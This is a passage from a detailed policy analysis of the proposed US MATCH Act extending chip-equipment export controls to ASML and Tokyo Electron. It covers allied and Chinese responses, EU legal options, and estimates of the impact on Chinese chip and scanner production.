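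The older collection mostly leaves out threats that succeeded before anyone had to impose a sanction, which may be the most successful cases. A newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, includes them and covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. In 2013, Navin Bapat and colleagues used an earlier version to test many proposed explanations of success in different combinations. Only two, neither of them alliance, held up consistently: severe costs for the target and the involvement of an international institution.

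Extending American controls could impose severe costs, given how much ASML sells to China. But the MATCH Act involves no multilateral institution. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and decides by consensus.

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) is closer to the bill's subject because it examines how countries get others to join their sanctions. In 99 cases, Martin found more cooperation when the leading country accepted significant costs itself and when an international institution had endorsed the effort. The first finding suggests that the 2022 American restrictions on Lam and Applied Materials may have done more to persuade allies than the threat that backed them.

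None of these studies separates threats that a legislature made mandatory from threats that a president could drop. Few of their cases concern export controls on a third country. The samples also have selection bias, because governments tend to make threats when they expect them to work, and private threats between allies often leave no record. The results give some reason to expect that a credible threat would persuade the Netherlands or Japan, but they don't show that a statutory deadline would make the threat more credible.

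### The 2025 bargain with China

Opponents of the bill also cite a deal with Beijing as proof that a flexible export rule can win concessions. On 30 September 2025 BIS published its affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, both sides suspended their measures for a year.

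The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists many more Chinese concessions. Beijing would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which the White House called the "de facto removal" of controls going back to 2023. It would also let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume shipments of the older chips that carmakers need, and drop investigations of American semiconductor companies. The United States also lowered some tariffs and suspended port measures against Chinese shipping, so the affiliates rule was only part of what it conceded.

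According to amuse on X, Trump could trade the suspension for concessions because he controlled the rule's timing. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says nearly the opposite, that China's export controls had helped pressure Washington into backing down. The order of events supports Bloomberg on one point. China announced its October controls after BIS had published the affiliates rule, so suspending both partly returned the two sides to where they had been in September. But the general licences for minerals that China had restricted earlier were a real gain for the United States, if China delivered them.

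Delivery has been incomplete. The Business Times' *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026) reports that China sent the United States an average of 479 tonnes of rare-earth magnets a month in the first half of 2026, down from 586 tonnes in 2022–2024. Global Trade Alert, a research group that tracks trade measures, found that China had meanwhile shipped about a quarter more magnets to the world than usual, so a general shortage cannot explain the fall. Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026) relays a finding that total American rare-earth imports remain nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions.

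These numbers do not prove that China broke the deal, because the magnet figures leave out magnets inside finished products and some American buyers may have found other suppliers. But White House and trade officials told Bloomberg that China was not keeping to the deal as the United States understood it. Trump was reluctant to press the point, and a president with the discretion to make a deal can also use it to overlook a breach.

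Both sides have since extended the truce briefly. In November 2026 China extended its pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, and its pause on the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States to 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes that China's general licensing requirements remain, as does its ban on exports to American military users. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. China has said that new American rules on AI chips violate the two leaders' agreement and has threatened countermeasures.

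The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the affiliates rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Five days before that date, BIS issued another rule that postponed the return until January. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS gave no substantive public reason. Beijing had little reason to fear a deadline that Washington could postpone with a notice in the Federal Register.

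A deadline in the MATCH Act would be harder to change, and once the waiver had run out, Trump could not lawfully offer China a further delay in exchange for minerals. ChinaTalk considers this a benefit because future administrations could no longer trade away controls on the machines. It looks much more like a loss to people who think Trump got something valuable in 2025 than to people who think China forced him to retreat.

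## How allied governments and China could respond

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act mainly because it thinks Washington has no right to set Dutch export policy, whatever the merits of tighter controls. In November 2026 a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that every country is responsible for its own security and must therefore set its own export controls. The spokesperson also called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) reports both remarks.

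### Who may decide where a Dutch machine goes

The argument for letting the Dutch decide whether to license a scanner for Shanghai is that the decision weighs security risks against costs, and a government answers to its own voters for that choice. On this view, an ally may argue, offer incentives or share intelligence, but may not decide for the Dutch or punish ASML for doing what Dutch law allows. This leaves open how strict Dutch controls should be. The previous Dutch government told the lower house of parliament during its 2024–2025 session that the Netherlands decides independently on export controls, and it tightened them in the same period.

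The American reply is that a country may attach conditions to its own technology, and that a company that dislikes them can buy its parts elsewhere. Omroep Brabant's *Tweede Kamer wil Amerikaanse maatregelen tegen ASML van tafel krijgen* explains that the bill would not change Dutch law but would put American restrictions on companies whose machines contain American hardware or software.

Mpanzu Bamenga, a Dutch member of parliament, objected that a single American screw worth less than 0.001% of a machine would let Washington decide where the machine goes. Under the present rules an ordinary screw would not do that, because it could be exported to China by itself without a licence. But the rules reach further than his complaint suggests, because a single Taiwanese chip made with American tools is enough to give Washington control over the machine.

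The American reply is strong for Cymer's lasers. Washington could stop Cymer from selling to ASML altogether, so a condition on the sale is a milder use of the same power, and ASML knows the condition when it buys. The reply is much weaker for the Taiwanese chip, because the chip factory bought the American etcher and ASML only bought a chip from the factory before selling a scanner to the Chinese customer. If conditions pass down the whole chain, any country that supplies an indispensable tool can restrict what its customers' customers sell.

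China made a similar claim in the rare-earth controls it announced in October 2025 and later suspended. Those controls would have required a Chinese licence for many foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. American officials can argue that their controls serve a better purpose, but they can hardly object that 0.1% is too small a share to justify requiring a licence.

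The reply is weakest for servicing. A Dutch engineer who uses his own tools to calibrate a scanner delivered in 2022 takes no new American product to China, and the original sale came with no condition on his work.

The Dutch argument is also incomplete, because the decision affects more than Dutch security. If a scanner helps China build better weapons, American and Japanese forces may face the danger before Dutch forces do. Washington therefore has a legitimate interest in the licence, but that doesn't settle who decides when allies disagree about the size of the risk.

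### Where governments stood in early December 2026

Sjoerdsma raised the Dutch objection in Washington in June, when he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, according to van Gerven (*Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, 2026). He had also answered written questions from parliament on 12 May (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026) and 15 June (Sjoerdsma, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026). According to ChinaTalk's summary of his letters to parliament, he opposed the bill's reach abroad.

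The campaign intensified after the bill's sponsors linked it to the defence bill. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sjoerdsma telling parliament on 26 November that if Congress passed the Act, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it". That confirms the request Amuse on X had reported without a source. The same day, the lower house called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", according to *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (Nieuws.nl, 2026). By 3 December it had decided to write to Congress directly, which *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) describes as an unusual step.

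Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" before a summit on 2 December, according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Later that week he announced his own appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

EU trade ministers discussed the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, on 30 November. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of a Politico report. Šefčovič also said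 that European controls had "no leakage", but the American complaint is mostly about sales that European rules allow.

Greer agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. Sjoerdsma replied in effect that implementing it was still "a choice that the administration can make". The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would respond if the law hurt European companies, but would not rush to take a position while Congress was still debating.

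Germany has its own industrial reasons to object. Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's main suppliers, are German, and Zeiss warned of a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies. Germany could also become a supplier ally under the bill if American officials listed scanner optics.

Japan's government had apparently taken no public position on the bill by early December, and its interests differ from those of the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, which gives Japan a reason to resist the bill. But Japan is also in a dispute with Beijing over Taiwan and may value American support too much to start a trade fight with Washington. It could also decide that its existing controls need only small changes.

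South Korea's government appears to have been equally quiet. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* suggests that Samsung and SK Hynix might gain if Chinese memory makers lost service for their machines. But both companies run chip factories in China that need foreign equipment and engineers. The House substitute exempts existing plants from the sales controls and probably from the servicing controls, so Seoul may care most about how officials apply that exemption.

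Some allied officials want tighter controls but oppose the bill. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), the Dutch government justified its first national controls by citing the importance of chips for future military and civilian uses. Dutch military intelligence reported in April 2024 that Chinese spies had targeted the country's semiconductor industry. At the November meeting, the Polish deputy minister Michał Baranowski urged the EU and the United States to cooperate on China policy instead of threatening each other. None of these statements endorses the MATCH Act, but they show that American negotiators would find some Europeans who share the worry behind it.

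### How allies could change their own rules

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Article 9 lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power for its scanner rules, so it can add machines to them without an EU vote, though it must notify the Commission and the other member states.

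American pressure is not one of the permitted reasons for restricting exports, but public security is, and the EU's Court of Justice reads it broadly. In *Werner* (1995), a case about a German company's furnace for Libya, the court accepted that serious disturbance to a country's foreign relations can affect its security. A Dutch government that wanted to match American controls could probably find a lawful reason.

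Servicing is harder to control under EU law. The regulation covers technical assistance by people and companies established in the EU, and mainly when officials have told them that the equipment may serve certain military or weapons uses. Requiring a licence for all repairs in Chinese fabs would probably take further Dutch legislation. Even then, the requirement might not cover a Chinese engineer employed by ASML's Chinese subsidiary. To match the American controls fully, the Dutch might have to apply their own law abroad in the way they object to in the bill.

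Japan controls goods and technology under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and ministers can add items without a new law. The industry ministry published its draft of the 2023 equipment controls on 31 March, took public comments, issued the final rule on 23 May and put it into force two months later.

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules of 2023 named China as the target. In April 2023, after a newspaper reported a Chinese warning, a Dutch minister told the lower house of parliament in a letter that the planned Dutch controls were country-neutral. The Netherlands could keep its rules country-neutral and still meet much of the MATCH Act's test by refusing nearly all applications for China.

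### What the EU could do against the bill

The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The MATCH Act is not listed, but the Commission could add it unless the European Parliament or the member states objected within two months. Attaching the Act to the NDAA would not prevent the Commission from adding it, because the annex already includes parts of earlier American defence acts.

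Adding the Act to the EU's blocking statute might hurt ASML, the company the EU wanted to help. ASML would have to break either European law by obeying BIS or American law by ignoring it. It could ask the Commission for permission to comply with BIS if not complying would seriously damage its interests, which seems likely because it needs lasers from San Diego. Many large European companies left Iran in 2018 even though the EU had just updated the statute to protect trade with Iran. The EU might gain more by threatening to add the Act than by adding it.

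The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, fits the dispute better. It applies when a non-EU country uses or threatens trade restrictions to make the EU or a member state adopt a particular policy. The MATCH Act would do almost exactly this by threatening restrictions on Dutch machines unless the Dutch government adopts matching controls. The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on access to public contracts or export controls of its own.

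But before the EU finds that a country has coerced it, it must also consider whether that country has a legitimate and internationally recognised concern, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter through international coordination. The bill requires negotiations, which would therefore help the United States defend itself against such a finding. A finding also needs a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 member states with 65% of the EU's population. A government can support the Dutch at a meeting much more easily than it can vote for measures against the United States.

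The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) says Brussels is preparing for a possible trade confrontation. Metro reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament the EU should quickly look for ways to protect itself. Neither report says the Commission has opened a formal procedure.

A case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) would be slow and uncertain. The United States would claim a national security exemption. The WTO has also had no working appeals body since 2019, so a losing party can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

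### The Sensor case

A Dutch court has refused to apply American export controls before. In May 1982 a French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, ground-vibration sensors that help locate oil, from Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company. The geophones were for the Soviet Union. In June, when Ronald Reagan extended his pipeline controls to American-owned companies abroad, Sensor refused to deliver.

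The French buyer sued in The Hague. On 17 September, in fast-track proceedings, the president of the district court ordered Sensor to deliver or pay a penalty for each day of delay. Dutch law governed the contract, and he could take account of a foreign rule only if it was compatible with international law.

He found that it was not. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad, but a 1956 treaty between the two countries treated a company formed under Dutch law as Dutch, whoever owned it. A state may also act against threats to its security from abroad, but he did not think this covered the foreign policy aims of the pipeline controls. Finally, he could not see how a non-American company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects inside the United States.

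Two differences weaken the Sensor case as a precedent for ASML. Sensor's only relevant link to the United States was its American owner, whereas the current rules are based on American parts and tools. The MATCH Act's justification is also military security, which fits the exception for threats from abroad better than Reagan's protest over Poland did. A judge today might still reject American jurisdiction over a machine whose only American link is a Taiwanese chip made with American tools, but would probably accept it more readily for a machine with an American laser.

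Someone would also have to sue. A Chinese fab could try to enforce its contract with ASML, but a careful seller's contract excuses the seller when export controls prevent delivery. Even if a Dutch court ordered ASML to deliver a scanner, the order would not bind BIS, which could still restrict ASML's supply of American lasers if it complied.

### Which routes fit the bill's timetable

The times in the table are based on the assumption that Congress enacts the bill on 20 December 2026 and governments begin responding that day. The times for national controls, the blocking statute and Dutch court proceedings come from past cases, and the others come from the procedures for each response.

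| Route | Main steps | Time | Earliest likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch national controls | Minister writes and publishes a rule; notifies Brussels | 177 days in 2023, from announcement to force | 15 June 2027 |
| Japanese national controls | Draft, public comments, final rule, notice period | 114 days in 2023, from draft to force | 13 April 2027 |
| EU blocking statute | Commission adds the Act; Parliament and member states may object | 91 days in 2018, from the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal | 21 March 2027 |
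| EU anti-coercion instrument | Commission examines; member states vote; Commission chooses a response | Normally up to 4 months, then 8–10 weeks, then up to 6 months | Finding by June 2027; countermeasures by December |
| Dutch court | Buyer sues; judge rules in fast-track proceedings | 87 days in 1982, from the American rule to the judgment | About three months after an American rule |
| WTO | 60 days of talks, then a panel | Usually more than a year | 2028 |

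At their 2023 pace, both allies could meet the House substitute's deadline of 17 August, but the Dutch would miss amendment 6585's deadline of 19 May. If the Dutch waited for the official lists, they would finish around 13 September under the substitute and would need the waiver. In 2024, Dutch controls took effect only a day after they were announced, so a slow response would mostly reflect reluctance.

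The EU could probably make a finding of coercion before August, but if each stage took the full time allowed, it would not impose countermeasures until months after the extended controls began. The Commission could shorten the delay by starting its examination while the bill is still a threat.

### What China has already done

China has punished the Netherlands and Japan before, but it has seldom openly linked the punishment to chipmaking machines. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its first scanner controls, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics, to any country. The timing suggests a response to the American, Dutch and Japanese controls, but Beijing gave national security as its reason.

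The dispute over Nexperia hit Europe harder. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it block major company decisions, because it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after China had begun allowing shipments again.

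According to Dutch court records, American officials had told the Dutch that June that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid American restrictions. So Beijing has already retaliated against the Netherlands in a dispute connected to American rules, and it did so within a week.

Japan has faced pressure for another reason. Its relations with China worsened after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In September 2026 China began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that chip factories use to form thin films. Beijing called this an anti-dumping measure and had also restricted exports to Japanese firms of goods with military uses, according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi,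 2026). Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* reports that Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said export rules "targeting only Japan" broke with international practice.

Such measures may also hurt Chinese chip factories, because Japan is the leading producer of the chemical's ultrapure grade and companies in China pay the deposits.

China has also acted against private organisations that helped apply American restrictions. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 China announced measures against seven American entities, including a testing company it accused of assisting the Federal Communications Commission. China has not taken such measures against ASML, but it could make the same accusation if ASML followed an American order to stop repairs.

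### What China could do to companies that comply

China has called the MATCH Act "technological terrorism" but appears to have announced no specific measure against Dutch or Japanese companies over it. Its most direct legal tool is its blocking rules of January 2021, which apply when a foreign law improperly stops Chinese people or companies from trading with a third country. An American ban on ASML's sales to SMIC fits that description closely.

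A Chinese company affected by such a ban, including ASML's Chinese subsidiary, must report it to the commerce ministry within 30 days. The ministry may then order companies not to comply. If ASML obeyed the American rule anyway, SMIC could sue it for damages in a Chinese court. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) mentions this legal risk but does not estimate the damages. ASML has offices, staff and stocks of parts in China, so a Chinese court would have assets it could seize.

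China's blocking rules probably would not apply if the Netherlands imposed the same restriction itself, because a Dutch law on Dutch exports to China involves no third country. Beijing would have to respond with other powers, such as its 2021 law against foreign sanctions or its controls on minerals, and it could use them against the Netherlands.

The Act rewards allies that write the rules themselves, but fear of Chinese retaliation gives the Dutch government a reason to let Washington do it. Sjoerdsma said his talks with Chinese ministers had not left him with the impression that Beijing would retaliate against the Netherlands if the Act passed, because it understood that the decision lay in Washington. If The Hague adopted matching controls to avoid an extension of the American ones, it could no longer tell Beijing that the decision was Washington's. ASML might still prefer Dutch rules,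 since they would allow sales in exceptional cases and keep the company from falling under China's blocking rules.

Chinese restrictions on rare earths are probably the larger threat to European industry. China could delay licences for the magnets and other parts that machine makers and carmakers need, without announcing any link to the bill. But wide restrictions would push buyers towards other suppliers. Retaliating against the Dutch while they lobby against the bill would also make little sense, because Beijing wants Europe to oppose Washington on this issue.

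### Whether the bill would damage alliances

Critics argue that the bill would make allies less willing to cooperate with the United States on security in general. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that the bill needs allies who share the American view of the threat, but that Europe's main security problem is Russia. It adds that Europeans are already suspicious because Washington appears to be accommodating Moscow.

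The pipeline quarrel is some evidence against the broadest version of this claim, because a serious dispute over exports did not stop the United States and West Germany from cooperating on defence. In November 1983, a year after Reagan lifted the pipeline controls, West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American nuclear missiles on its territory. But both policies concerned the Soviet Union, which West Germany feared as much as the United States did. The MATCH Act asks Europeans to give up trade with China while they worry mainly about Russia, so the 1983 example is only partly reassuring.

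The Dutch and other European ministers quoted in late November and early December threatened trade measures at most. None proposed withdrawing from a military programme or ending intelligence sharing. A lasting break in defence cooperation over this bill alone therefore looks unlikely.

Cooperation on export controls is at greater risk. American officials need allied customs data, licensing records and tips about suspicious buyers, and the bill gives them no power to demand these. Šefčovič offered closer coordination "through dialogue and on an equal footing". If Washington overruled the Dutch on ASML's sales, Dutch officials would have less reason to share what they know about a Chinese buyer, and BIS would find it harder to detect unlicensed repairs.

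## What matched controls would do to chip production in China

If the Netherlands and Japan matched American controls, or Washington imposed them under the MATCH Act, Chinese chipmakers would lose access to new immersion scanners and much of the service that keeps their existing ones running. The bill's supporters expect this to hurt advanced chip production. Losing service would probably hurt sooner, because Chinese companies have been buying machines ahead of need for years and cannot stockpile maintenance in the same way.

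### The scanners already in China

The most detailed count of China's immersion scanners comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington group that favours a ban. It estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 of them from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, excluding imports by foreign-owned fabs in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, 270 are NXT:1980i machines and 28 are newer models, so about 45 must be older. It is unclear how many of the machines are running.

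The "more than 300" machines that IO+ mentions are probably the same ones, though IO+ calls them simply ASML systems in another article. The press also cites a figure of about 1,400, which is too high for immersion scanners alone. It most likely covers everything ASML has installed in China, including measuring machines and "dry" scanners, which print without the film of water. Only 129 of the 374 DUV machines that ASML sold worldwide in 2024 were immersion models, according to Fedasiuk and Torres' *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

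CTS estimates that China bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Tom's Hardware could not reconstruct those numbers from ASML's published accounts. Fedasiuk and Torres also get about 90 for 2024, by multiplying the 129 machines by China's 70% share of immersion sales. CTS may have used the same calculation, so the agreement between the two estimates does little to confirm the figure.

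### What a sales ban would stop

A sales ban would probably do little to Chinese memory production for a couple of years. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that CXMT and YMTC had bought enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik*. Clubic's *RAM : CXMT et YMTC ont accumulé en masse des machines DUV d'ASML* attributes the claim to a single source. If the claim is right, the two companies could keep growing until about autumn 2029 without another delivery.

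They also have time to buy more before the House substitute's likely deadline for allies in August 2027. ASML's sales to China more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, rising from 14% to 23% of its machine sales, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Some buyers may have been buying early because of the bill, but ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, attributed the increase to new Chinese factories opening and strong demand for mainstream chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026).

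CXMT's recent growth is consistent with stockpiling. The company makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and its share of worldwide DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Lee Joo-wan, an analyst quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *After stock market whiplash, Korea's chip industry now faces growing China risk*, thinks Chinese memory makers gained so quickly because in 2025 they began using machines they had bought ahead of American sanctions.

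CXMT's three fabs can each process around 100,000 wafers a month. Morgan Stanley estimates that the total could reach 500,000 by 2028, about 15% of the world's DRAM capacity. According to the Financial Times, CXMT already owns the scanners it needs for that growth, and a ban in August 2027 would not start to limit it until the end of the decade. The size of SMIC's scanner reserve is less clear.

### Whether scanners limit Huawei's output

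Huawei designs the Ascend processors that Chinese AI companies use in place of Nvidia's, and SMIC is its main Chinese manufacturer. Fedasiuk and Torres cite reported shipments of 800,000 Ascend-class accelerators in 2025. Most of these contained dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies. As its stock of TSMC dies runs out, Huawei needs more dies from Chinese fabs.

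By a rough calculation, Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies needs only eight or nine immersion scanners. The calculation assumes that a wafer has room for 80 of these large dies and that only 20% work, the lowest yield Fedasiuk and Torres give for SMIC's newer 5-nanometre process. Each wafer then produces 16 good dies, so 1.6 million dies take 100,000 wafers. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, a dozen or so of which need two to four exposures each. At about 100 exposures per wafer, all done on immersion scanners, the total is 10 million exposures. An NXT:1980i that never stopped could make 2.4 million exposures a year, so one working at half that rate would make 1.2 million.

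CTS's estimate leads to a similar result. It estimates that one NXT:1980i could support production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-class chips a year if the fab had the other equipment it needed, according to the Russian article *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). Each 910C combines two dies, so 1.6 million dies would require about eight scanners. Tom's Hardware considers some of CTS's estimates questionable. But even if both calculations are five times too optimistic, about 40 scanners would be enough, and China has imported nearly 300 suitable ones.

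Making phone processors, memory and older chips takes up machines that could make Ascend chips. But a shortage of scanners probably isn't what limits Ascend production today, and a ban on new ones would not reduce it soon. If SMIC ran short, Beijing could move scanners from fabs that make older chips. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's present output at only 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. Most of that shortfall must come from other problems, such as poor yields and a lack of suitable memory.

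### High-bandwidth memory

AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips and placed beside the processor. The United States bars Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling it to China. As of November 2026, no Chinese company could make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT is reportedly making early batches of HBM3E, a recent generation, before fully qualifying the process, but its share prospectus lists no HBM project. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer.

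Matched controls could matter more at CXMT, which makes memory, than at SMIC. CXMT prints the finest features of its latest DRAM by patterning the same layer four times, so it depends on well-maintained scanners. Stacking the chips also takes etching and deposition machines, which the House substitute no longer lists by name but may still cover. If memory limits Huawei's accelerator output in 2027, CXMT's loss of Tokyo Electron's engineers could reduce that output more than SMIC's loss of new scanners.

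### How long machines run without their makers

Published estimates of what would happen if servicing stopped offer little evidence, and the three cited here report no measurements. Fedasiuk and Torres say the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all the allied machines in China's advanced fabs would be inoperable within a year, but doubts that the fabs would stop. IO+ says, without giving a source, that yields would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months.

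When a scanner is poorly maintained, its lasers weaken and its moving parts wear, so it spends more time out of use and aligns layers less accurately. Chips that need several exposures per layer can tolerate less of this than chips that need only one, so poor maintenance should hurt advanced chips before older ones.

Breakdowns and lower yields compound to reduce output. Suppose a plant has 100 scanners that run 90% of the time, and 40% of its chips work. Under a sales ban, it can still install 30 more scanners from stock, which raises output by 30%. If servicing then stops, and the scanners run 70% of the time and 30% of the chips work, output falls to about 76% of the original level, or 58% without the added scanners. These numbers are invented, and they assume that scanners limit the plant's output. A plant with spare scanners could make up for the breakdowns but not for the lower yield.

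After the American controls of October 2022, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA pulled staff out of some advanced Chinese fabs. SMIC kept making advanced chips and YMTC went on to build a third fab in Wuhan, so fabs can survive losing some important suppliers' engineers. But ASML and Tokyo Electron stayed, and a bill that removed them too would be a much harder test.

An earlier case had the opposite result. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese DRAM maker, on the Entity List. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days, and Jinhua's plan for mass production collapsed. Jinhua was still getting its first factory running and had little experience of its own. SMIC has run ASML scanners for many years, so it looks more like YMTC than Jinhua.

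Chinese fabs are already learning to do without ASML's support. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* relays a Financial Times report that several leading fabs, including SMIC's, have been upgrading older ASML scanners with reverse-engineered and grey-market parts. Fabs can also strip idle scanners for spares. If Huawei's processors need only a few dozen scanners, spares from the rest of the fleet could keep them running for some time. The fleet would not supply new software, however, or replacements for parts that wear out in every machine at about the same age.

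A servicing ban would therefore probably cause a gradual decline in production that began within a year or two and varied from fab to fab. A complete halt within a year is possible, but the public evidence for it is weak. This assumes that BIS refuses servicing licences. If it granted them freely, production would hardly change.

### Chinese immersion and EUV machines

In late July 2026 The Information and then Reuters reported that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had begun producing immersion scanners. Aishengna has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and The Information expected it to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far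 from matching ASML's.

Accounts of the programme differ. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) said deliveries were planned for later in the year. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said Aishengna had already delivered the first five machines. Clubic reports that Yuliangsheng plans 12 machines for 2026, though this may be the same programme under another name.

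Even 20 machines in 2027 would be less than a quarter of the number of NXT:1980i scanners that Chinese companies bought in 2025, and each would be less capable. TrendForce (2026) says that some of their critical components still come from Japan and that delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production. According to Clubic, the hardest parts are the projection lenses and a light source that stays stable at high power.

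The EUV effort is much further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype. People close to the project considered 2030 a realistic target, according to a copy of the report on the industry forum SemiWiki. *The Chip Insider®*, a newsletter from the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, disputes that this amounts to a lithography machine, because the project has only a light source, 20 times less powerful than Western ones. By August 2026 the prototype had made no chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

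AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese scanners will be in large-scale commercial use. One method assumes China will take as long as the whole industry did. ASML shipped its first machine using an earlier form of deep ultraviolet light in 1991, and TSMC began 7-nanometre production with immersion scanners 27 years later. SMEE built its first machine of the earlier kind in 2011, so the same interval gives 2038. The other method starts from Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype, which is judged similar to what ASML had in 2007. ASML needed another eight years to reach the NXT:1980i's level, so China would get there in 2033.

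The table sets the forecast beside the goals of China's "Made in China 2025" programme, as quoted in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The forecast dates are for immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips and EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips.

| | Goal for domestic production | Position in the second half of 2026 | Forecast of large-scale commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
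| Immersion scanner | Before 2025 | About five machines due in 2026, aimed at 28-nanometre chips | 2032–2038 |
| EUV scanner | Before 2030 | Prototype that has made no chips | 2037–2044 |

ASML's history is a single case, and the forecasters list reasons why China might go faster. Chinese engineers know which approach worked, the state funds the work, and former ASML employees have joined the EUV project. But Chinese suppliers have far less experience than Zeiss. Commercial use may also be too strict a test, because a government that accepts a 20% yield for AI chips might use a slow, unreliable scanner years before any company would choose to buy one.

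### Whether a ban would speed up the substitutes

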